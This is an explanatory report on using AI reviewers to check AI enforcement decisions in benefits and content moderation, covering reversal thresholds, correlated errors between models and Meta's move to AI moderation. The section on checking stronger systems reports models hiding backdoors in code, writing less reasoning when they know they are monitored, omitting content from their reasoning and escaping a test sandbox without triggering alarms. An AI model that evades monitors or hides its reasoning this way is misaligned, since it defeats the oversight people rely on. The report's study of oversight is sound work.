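The share of wrongful sanctions falls from 5% to about 1%. But nearly a third of the reviewer's 59,000 reversals are mistakes. Justified sanctions outnumber wrongful ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly reversing even 2% of them produces many mistakes.

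A reviewer of this kind can estimate the probability that each sanction is wrongful, and the office chooses the threshold above which it reverses the sanction. With a high threshold, the office reverses only glaring mistakes. Lowering the threshold reverses more wrongful sanctions, but also more justified ones. The middle row below shows the reviewer just described, and the other two show how it might perform at different thresholds.

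| Threshold for reversal | Wrongful sanctions caught | Justified sanctions reversed | Corrected | Wrongful and left standing | Justified and dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 30,000 | 20,000 | 4,750 |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| Low | 90% | 6% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 57,000 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one rescues another 10,000 people and lets off another 14,250 violators, or about 1.4 for each person rescued. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one lets off 7.6 violators for each additional person rescued. The ratio rises because the review catches the easy errors first, and the remaining errors look more and more like justified cases.

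The threshold for reversing a sanction depends on how bad each error is. If a wrongful sanction does *k* times as much harm as dropping a justified one, the office should reverse whenever the probability that the sanction is wrongful exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). For a hidden comment, *k* might be 1, and the office should reverse only when the sanction is more likely wrong than right. If stopping an innocent family's benefit is nine times as bad as paying an ineligible one a little longer, the office should reverse whenever the probability exceeds 10%. The formula assumes that the reviewer's probabilities are accurate, so that about 10% of the cases it marks as 10% are wrongful. It also requires the office to state how much harm it is willing to do to innocent people, which few agencies would want to publish.

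The same reviewer's results depend heavily on how often the deciding AI is wrong. If it had reviewed HMRC's 13,700 wrongful benefit stops and 9,600 justified ones, it would have reversed about 10,960 of the wrongful stops and 192 of the justified ones, though no reviewer could have done this from the travel data alone. If only 0.5% of a million sanctions were wrongful, it would reverse 4,000 wrongful sanctions and 19,900 justified ones, nearly five bad reversals for every good one. As the deciding AI improves, a reviewer with fixed error rates eventually does more harm than good, unless the office raises the threshold or treats a wrongful sanction as far worse than dropping a justified one.

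An office can reduce this trade-off by sending doubtful cases to staff instead of reversing them. At ten minutes each, the 59,000 cases in the middle row would take about 1,230 eight-hour shifts to review, compared with about 20,800 for all one million. About two-thirds of the sanctions sent to staff would be wrongful, so staff would have much less reason than the benefits clerk to assume that the deciding AI was right, although they might trust the AI reviewer's doubts too readily instead. The 10,000 wrongful sanctions that the AI reviewer confirmed would still take effect without anyone checking them.

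A better reviewer can reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. Elasky and colleagues' result is encouraging because their critics reduced one kind of error while the other stayed about the same.

### AI judges and human judges

Accurate enforcement also requires applying a rule to the facts. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges at this task, using a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that the judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

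Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, and law students had behaved the same way. The professional judges responded to sympathy instead of precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it applies the legal rule and ignores other considerations.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a follow-up that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. Judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a complicated dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude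 gave in two fictional cases with those of 123 retired judges, and the models' sentences varied significantly less.

This consistency is valuable for most enforcement decisions. A user should not lose an account because one reviewer is stricter than the next, and a reviewer that ignores how likeable a claimant seems may also ignore other things it should, such as race, though these experiments did not test that. But a formalist reviewer is only as good as its rules. It can spare the family that stayed abroad for ten weeks with a child in hospital, because the benefit rules provide for exceptions. It would have applied Michigan's policy on averaged wages in every case, while a more lenient examiner might occasionally have let someone off.

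Posner doubts that AI will displace judges. He thinks judging depends on experience and social context as well as rules, and that AI has learned the official version of law from the reasoning in published opinions, which may differ from how judges really decide. He would also keep close calls for people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His objection is serious for a war crimes appeal but has less force for a late-filing fine, where the office wants the official version followed to the letter.

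### Checking a stronger system

Most of the designs so far work best when the reviewer is at least as capable as the deciding AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies weaker reviewers using four games between an overseer, the "Guard", and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, the "Houdini". In Mafia, the Guards are villagers who must identify a hidden killer. In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for sabotage hidden in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

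Engels and colleagues rated the models with Elo, a chess rating system that converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). Equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

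"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed in four games when the AI being overseen is 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability: 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap widens. These figures already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would give only a 51% chance overall.

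Debate did better than the other games because more capable Guards judged better, while more capable Houdinis gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped Houdini much more than Guard, mostly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. The structure of the task can therefore matter as much as the size of the capability gap between Guard and Houdini.

Enforcement decisions are easier to oversee than these games, because a deciding AI that mistakes an unused ticket for emigration has made an ordinary error and isn't trying to hide it. An agency can also avoid the gap between the two AIs, because review covers far fewer cases than detection. HMRC stopped payments to only about 0.4% of the families it screened. An agency with similar numbers could screen with a cheap model and pay for the best one available to review the sanctions. If it also uses the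 best model for the original decision, though, no stronger model is left to check it.

### What the reviewer can inspect

An AI reviewer can examine the evidence, the reasons given for the decision, or the text the deciding AI wrote while working towards it. Evidence is the most useful because the reviewer can check it against sources outside the AI. It can look for a payslip, ask the airline whether the family boarded, or read the whole conversation around a reported post. This requires access to other records, which an agency may have good privacy reasons to limit. Without that access, the reviewer can only reread the travel match that misled the deciding AI.

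Much of the evidence comes from the accused, who have a strong incentive to present it in their favor. People already tailor appeals to the human who will read them, and they will learn to do the same for an AI reviewer. Carro and colleagues call exploiting a judge's biases "judge hacking", and both human and AI judges are vulnerable to it. A reviewer that checks claims against records is harder to mislead than one that weighs how convincing an appeal sounds.

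It also matters when the reviewer learns what the deciding AI concluded. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and simply agreed with them. This looks a lot like the clerk's anchoring, but the remedy, which is too expensive with human staff, is much cheaper with AI. For the price of a model call, the office can give an AI reviewer the file without the finding, record its answer and look at the cases where the two systems differ. None of these experiments tested this remedy on real sanctions.

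Stated reasons are easier to obtain and less reliable. A reviewer can check whether the cited post exists and whether the rule covers it. But a model can write a plausible justification for a decision it reached in some other way. Posner makes this point about AI judges, and *RTLReviewBench* recommends treating a reviewer's explanations as claims to verify, especially if the reviewer rejects a lot of work. Well-written reasons may make a bad sanction harder to spot.

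The model's reasoning, often called its chain of thought, seems to give a reviewer better evidence. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another AI can read them. The study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions. In a benefits case, the reasoning might show that the deciding AI noticed a missing return flight but never considered that the records might be incomplete.

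The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how far others can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (UK AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). In December 2026 the institute warned that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

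One of these properties is that the model needs to write its reasoning down at all. According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best earlier model in the tests could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Casework is different from mathematics, but the deciding AI may soon settle a file that would take a clerk ten minutes without leaving any trace of how it did so, even if it isn't hiding anything.

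Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their reasoning text. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions. OpenAI has also found, as 凤凰网 also reports, that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn that they are being monitored. Telling a deciding AI about the reviewer could therefore leave the reviewer with less reasoning to read.

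An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), suggests that these trends follow from ordinary progress. Better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, while later training by trial and error can increase its control over what it writes. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

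A monitor that sees only actions can also miss escapes. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

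These tests concern AI that tries to evade control, which a system that stops benefits would not normally try to do. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The practical risk for an enforcement office is more ordinary. If its AI reviewer relies mainly on reading the deciding AI's reasoning, the review may get weaker each time the agency upgrades its model, and the approval rate alone would not show this. Upgrades would weaken the review much less if the reviewer checked the original payslip.

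## What happens when the AI reviewer shares the errors of the AI it checks?

An AI reviewer with a low error rate can still be a poor safeguard if it makes mistakes about the same people as the deciding AI. Two systems have correlated errors when they are both wrong on the same cases more often than would happen by chance.

### The value of a second opinion

Suppose the deciding AI and the reviewer each have probability *p* of finding a violation when a person broke no rule, and a sanction requires both to find one. If the two systems err independently, an innocent person is sanctioned with probability *p*².

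To allow for correlation, score each system 1 when it errs and 0 when it doesn't. Each score has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both systems err, minus *p*². Their correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives:

probability that both err = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 5%, a single AI would wrongly sanction 50,000 of a million innocent people. Adding a reviewer reduces that number as follows.

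| Correlation *ρ* | Wrongful sanctions that remain | Share of the deciding AI's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 12,000 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 26,250 | 47.5% |
| 0.8 | 40,500 | 19% |
| 1 | 50,000 | 0% |

If the two AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.5, more than ten times as many innocent people are sanctioned as when the errors are independent. An office that tests the reviewer on a random sample of innocent people will measure 95% accuracy and may expect the reviewer to catch 95% of wrongful sanctions, but the reviewer will catch fewer than half. To learn the real figure, the office has to test the reviewer on cases that the deciding AI got wrong.

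The formula applies only when both systems have the same error rate. If the rates are *p* and *q*, the probability that both err is *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). The formula also uses one correlation for all cases, although two models might err independently on spam but make almost the same errors on sarcasm.

When two AIs make correlated errors, they let off fewer real violators than independent AIs would. Suppose each AI would let off 5% of a million violators, and a sanction requires both to find a violation. Independent systems would let off 97,500 violators, but systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would let off only 73,750, because they often let off the same people. The more the two systems' errors coincide, the more the pair behaves like a single AI, which lets off fewer violators but wrongly sanctions more innocent people.

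### Programs that fail together

Engineers argued about the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps. Reliability calculations for such systems generally assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

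*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before it was run on a million more. Six versions never failed on those million tests, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of them. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

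The students had been told not to discuss the work, yet programs from both universities shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the instructions, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and people who have never met may get them wrong in the same way.

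Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment had tested one small program, and Knight and Leveson had said that their result did not mean the technique never works.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Some groups of programs from different vendors, written in different languages, failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw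 the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

### How similar are the models?

Language models share errors on ordinary questions too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a task rating job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

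These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of *ρ*. In a yes-or-no decision, two models that are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. The factors that predicted agreement are more useful for enforcement. Models from the same company, with the same underlying architecture or of similar size had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. An office that picks the two best models on the market may therefore be picking two that tend to make the same errors.

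Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt weak, but when one model underrated a good applicant, the next was more likely to do the same. A banned user whose appeal goes to another AI could have the same problem.

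Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to correct for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

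Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative value means they agree less often. With more than two options, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, when available, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident answer. For two equally accurate models that each give a plain yes or no, CAPA equals *ρ*.

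Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers by 39 others, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's larger Llama models. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The likely reason, described by Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

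*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar preference by comparing how judges from four families of open models rated the same family's answers. Judges from that family favored them by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. If a reviewer treats sanctions the same way, it will confirm too many of those a related model proposes.

The most worrying result from Goel and colleagues is that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more like those of similarly accurate models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes the similarity, so they cannot show that the trend must continue. Still, an office that measured two models' shared errors last year should not assume that the figure holds for their successors.

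### What nine votes are worth

An office might hope to outvote the shared errors by adding reviewers. To see how far this works, take the average of *n* reviewers' error scores. If the reviewers are independent, the variance of that average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times larger. The effective number of votes is the number of independent reviewers whose average would vary by the same amount:

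effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine reviewers with a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent votes. Adding more reviewers at the same correlation can never raise the total above 1/*ρ*, which is 2.

This formula assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) derive it for AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and warn that it does not predict how often the majority will be right. In one simulation, they added more and more cases on which a subgroup of judges failed together. The effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while the panel's decisions got worse. An office should therefore use the effective number of votes as a warning about false confidence and measure the panel's accuracy separately.

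*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 such questions, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. People disagree on many of the questions, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes only a minority opinion. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

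Newer and more accurate judges did no better. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges, though from different companies, were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

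A panel of AI models sometimes does worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote missed some of these because the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels on products sold online. That panel beat every individual judge, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A unanimous panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, and an office with a good set of test cases should check whether one strong reviewer would do better.

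### Where shared errors come from

Two AI systems may make the same mistake because they learned from similar text, apply the same badly written rule, or read the same faulty evidence, or because one has seen the other's decision. Buying the reviewer from another vendor helps only with errors that come from training, and it doesn't prevent all of those.

The evidence is mixed on whether models with similar training share more errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If those figures held for two enforcement systems that each wrongly sanction 5% of innocent people, changing vendor would cut the wrongful sanctions from about 27,700 to about 18,700 per million innocent people. But Kohli found almost no difference between same-family and different-family pairs, and the most strongly correlated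 pair in that panel was Claude and Gemini, from rival companies. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear family effect in a test of rough numerical estimates.

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, which may explain why errors are still so correlated between models from different vendors. In content moderation, the models seem to have learned some of the same superficial cues. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested models from three vendors on YouTube comments, and all three wrongly flagged "Y'all are so toxic" as bullying, though the comment targeted nobody in particular.

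Using a different vendor's model as the reviewer doesn't fix a bad rule, such as Michigan's policy of averaging wages. The wording of a rule can also push models towards the same kind of error. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave several models different definitions of an unsafe post. Under one definition, all of them made far more errors by flagging harmless posts than by missing harmful ones. Under definitions that depended on intent or on actionable content, most errors in one of the same sets of comments were missed violations. The remedy is to test the rule itself on cases with known answers, and to rewrite it if every model errs in the same direction.

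Using a reviewer from a different vendor also doesn't help when the evidence is faulty, as HMRC's travel records were. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared three AI judges while varying what each could read. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but what the judges could read mattered more than which judge was used. They tested the judges on answers written by AI, but the finding should apply even more strongly to enforcement, where a single missing document can decide the case. A cheap reviewer with access to payslips would probably have protected more families from wrong decisions than an expensive one without access.

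The last cause is that the reviewer sees the first decision. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a system that checks whether marketing messages comply with the rules. An older model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, had put 222 messages in the wrong one of three categories. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then judged them again. Without seeing the earlier label, it corrected 21.6% of the errors and repeated the same wrong label 65.8% of the time. When it saw the label and a note that this was a repeat review, it corrected only 11.3% and repeated the wrong label 81.5% of the time.

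In this experiment, most of the shared errors occurred even when the reviewer had not seen the first decision, and seeing it made them more common. The researchers had picked messages that one model got wrong, so these were probably harder than average. Of 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had classified correctly on its own, it changed 17 to match a wrong label that the researchers had attached. A warning to ignore earlier results helped with these messages but not in a separate test with numerical scores. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the file is simpler and adds no expense.

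### Are people any more independent?

Human reviewers share errors too. Knight and Leveson's programmers were people, and so were the Michigan examiners whose decision trees gave the same answers as the software. A clerk who sees the AI's finding first is also prone to automation bias. A clerk who approves everything catches no wrongful sanctions (the bottom row of the table), while an AI reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the deciding AI's would still catch almost half.

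People who judge separately seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions as the AI panel would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, while the panel's nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favors people because the answer key was the majority opinion of human annotators, so a mistake shared by most people would count as the right answer. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a person who reads the file before seeing the AI's conclusion may add more than another model would, although few offices can spare the staff time for this kind of sign-off.

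A human reviewer can call the claimant, but an AI reviewer can request the same information. An office can also hide the first decision from either reviewer. For errors that come from the evidence or from anchoring on the first decision, the review procedure probably matters more than whether the reviewer is human.

### Choosing a reviewer that errs differently

A reviewer whose errors are only partly independent of the first AI's is still useful. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer spares 23,750 innocent people per million. Ron and colleagues also found that a single AI-written program failed on 387 of the million tests on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 131.

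One bad program produced 10,469 failures, more than half of all the individual failures, but two sound programs in a group of three could always outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests. Within each of the three languages, programs also failed together on 419 tests, which suggests that voting removed the isolated mistakes but not the shared one.

An office can measure its systems' errors and choose a reviewer that errs differently from the AI it checks. Error rates sometimes vary widely between models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Using OLMo to review Llama's decisions would spare many innocent users, but mainly because OLMo clears most users, including many real violators. An office could achieve something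 similar by raising its threshold for a sanction. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) offers a more useful contrast. Human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Several models flagged at least a third of the set, while Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% and still caught most of the posts that moderators had acted on.

The office should choose the reviewer that leaves the fewest shared errors, which may not be the most accurate one. Suppose the deciding AI wrongly sanctions 5% of innocent people. A reviewer with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.5 leaves 26,250 wrongful sanctions per million innocent people. A weaker reviewer, with a 10% error rate but a correlation of 0.1, leaves about 11,500. Such pairs may exist, since leading models and small open models had an average error correlation of just 0.07 in experiments by Hossain and colleagues.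 Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the small models, so more diversity did not guarantee a better result. The office also has to count the justified sanctions that a weaker reviewer would drop.

Comparing candidates in this way requires cases where the truth has been established. Hossain and colleagues use about 100 to choose between voting methods, but an office needs more to measure rare joint errors. Among 1,000 innocent people, two systems with 5% error rates would both err about 26 times if their correlation were 0.5, and two or three times if they were independent, a difference that is easy to see. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)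 describes a finer measure for questions with several possible answers. It also accounts for wrong answers that nearly every model tends to give, which helps distinguish a hard question from a close resemblance between two particular systems.

Testing whether two systems err independently gets much harder as errors become rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could show that separately written programs fail independently at the failure rates that aircraft require. If two enforcement systems each sanctioned one innocent person in 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would sanction the same innocent person once in 100 million cases. No office could check enough files to confirm that. Most enforcement systems are far less accurate, so for now the practical difficulty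 is choosing which files to check.

To find the errors that both systems make, an office has to draw a random sample from the cases on which they agree and check it against evidence that neither system has seen. Many offices would instead check the cases on which the systems disagree, since an escalation rule sends those to staff. At a correlation of 0.5, the systems in the example disagree about 47,500 innocent people per million, and the 26,250 people whom both wrongly sanction are not among them.

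## What happened when Meta moved enforcement and appeals towards AI?

Most of the evidence about AI reviewers comes from experiments with known right answers, but Meta has used them on real users. In about 18 months, it went from using language models to assess some posts to having them handle roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people. It has published little about the results, so outsiders have to judge them from press statements, users' complaints and European appeal figures.

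### From a second opinion to half of all reviews

In January 2025 Meta announced its biggest moderation overhaul since the period after the 2016 American election, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. The company ended its fact-checking programme and disclosed that language models had begun to give a second opinion on some content before it took action. An AI reviewer used this way is an extra safeguard, because if a takedown still needs the original finding, a second check can prevent a wrongful takedown but can't cause one.

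By May, Meta went further and said that language models were starting to outperform people in selected policy areas, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025).

In March 2026, Meta (2026) published a plan for more advanced AI systems to take over a growing share of enforcement over the next few years, reducing its reliance on the outside firms that supply reviewers. Meta reported that in early tests, one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages.

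Meta made the change faster than "the next few years" suggests. Citing the Financial Times, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarizes the same Financial Times report but says the share reached half in 2025. If that date is right, much of the switch happened before Meta announced the plan.

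heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that the switch should save billions of dollars. Insiders said that Meta wanted the money for its AI investments, which Meta denies. The models had learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for the work but told staff to move to its own model, Muse Spark. An accuracy test on one of these models says little about the other, and Meta has not said which of them its published figures describe.

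Contractors lost work first. In the spring, Meta also announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its own workforce, and Constantin reports that those who left included people who had judged accounts and appeals. According to a Reuters investigation described by Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, Meta's leaders had at one point planned to shrink teams by 60%, before Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed his mind. In November, employees told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Such cuts would make it harder to bring human review back.

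### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains how the company tests an AI system before it makes real decisions. Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, requires it to meet accuracy benchmarks, and deploys it only once it consistently beats existing methods. Staff track its accuracy after deployment. The procedure is sensible, but Meta gives no figures for the benchmarks.

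In the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, Meta says that its newer systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and find 10% more real violations. This is quite plausible, because many of the people the AI replaced had to work fast, and language models handle satire and new slang better than older software. If both figures are right, Meta has reduced both wrongful sanctions and missed violations.

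The strength of the claim depends first on who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta implies, without quite stating, that its experienced reviewers supplied the correct answers. They probably know the company's rules better than anyone else, so they are a reasonable choice to judge whether a post breaks one. But a mistake then means a disagreement with Meta's own experts, so the test can't detect errors that the experts share. Models trained on reviewers' earlier decisions have also learned to agree with those reviewers. If Michigan's fraud examiners had written the answer key for a test of MiDAS, every finding based on averaged wages would have counted as correct.

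Meta has not published the number of cases, how it chose them, or how the results vary by policy and language. An average can hide large differences, so it reveals little about how well the AI handles, for example, sarcasm in Portuguese. Suppose that adult sexual solicitation, where Meta reported a drop of over 60%, had produced a fifth of the human reviewers' mistakes. A 60% drop there would reduce the total by 12%, so an overall drop of 13% would mean almost no improvement anywhere else. If it had produced a quarter of their mistakes, the AI would have done slightly worse than people in the remaining categories combined. This is only an illustration, because the two results may come from different tests.

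The percentages are also relative, so they don't show how often the AI is wrong. If people make 100 mistakes on a set of posts, the AI makes 87, whether the set has a thousand posts or a million. The Oversight Board once used a million mistakes a day as an illustration, and 13% fewer would still leave 870,000. Cheaper review may also lead Meta to review more posts. If the AI checks 15% more posts of the same kind than people did, it makes as many mistakes in total as they did.

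The figure also does not show how well AI handles appeals, because Meta's statement concerns enforcement against content. Measuring how well AI handles appeals would require a separate test on bans that Meta already knew to be wrongful.

According to heise, some Meta employees complained that the rollout was too fast, that the metrics were inadequate, and that models were blocking or hiding harmless posts. Meta rejects this criticism. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Meta wants to justify the spending and its staff may fear for their jobs, so there is good reason to want the test data.

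### Who decides an appeal against a ban?

In March, Meta gave two slightly different accounts of what people would still do. It announced that they would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals of account disablement. In describing its testing procedure, Meta went further and said that expert teams would make the final decision on those appeals. The second account amounts to human sign-off, while the first might be true even if people only wrote the instructions and checked samples.

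Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Constantin, citing a New York Times report of 21 July, writes that Meta told her in March 2026 that it had marked the accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never told her which post had broken the rule. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

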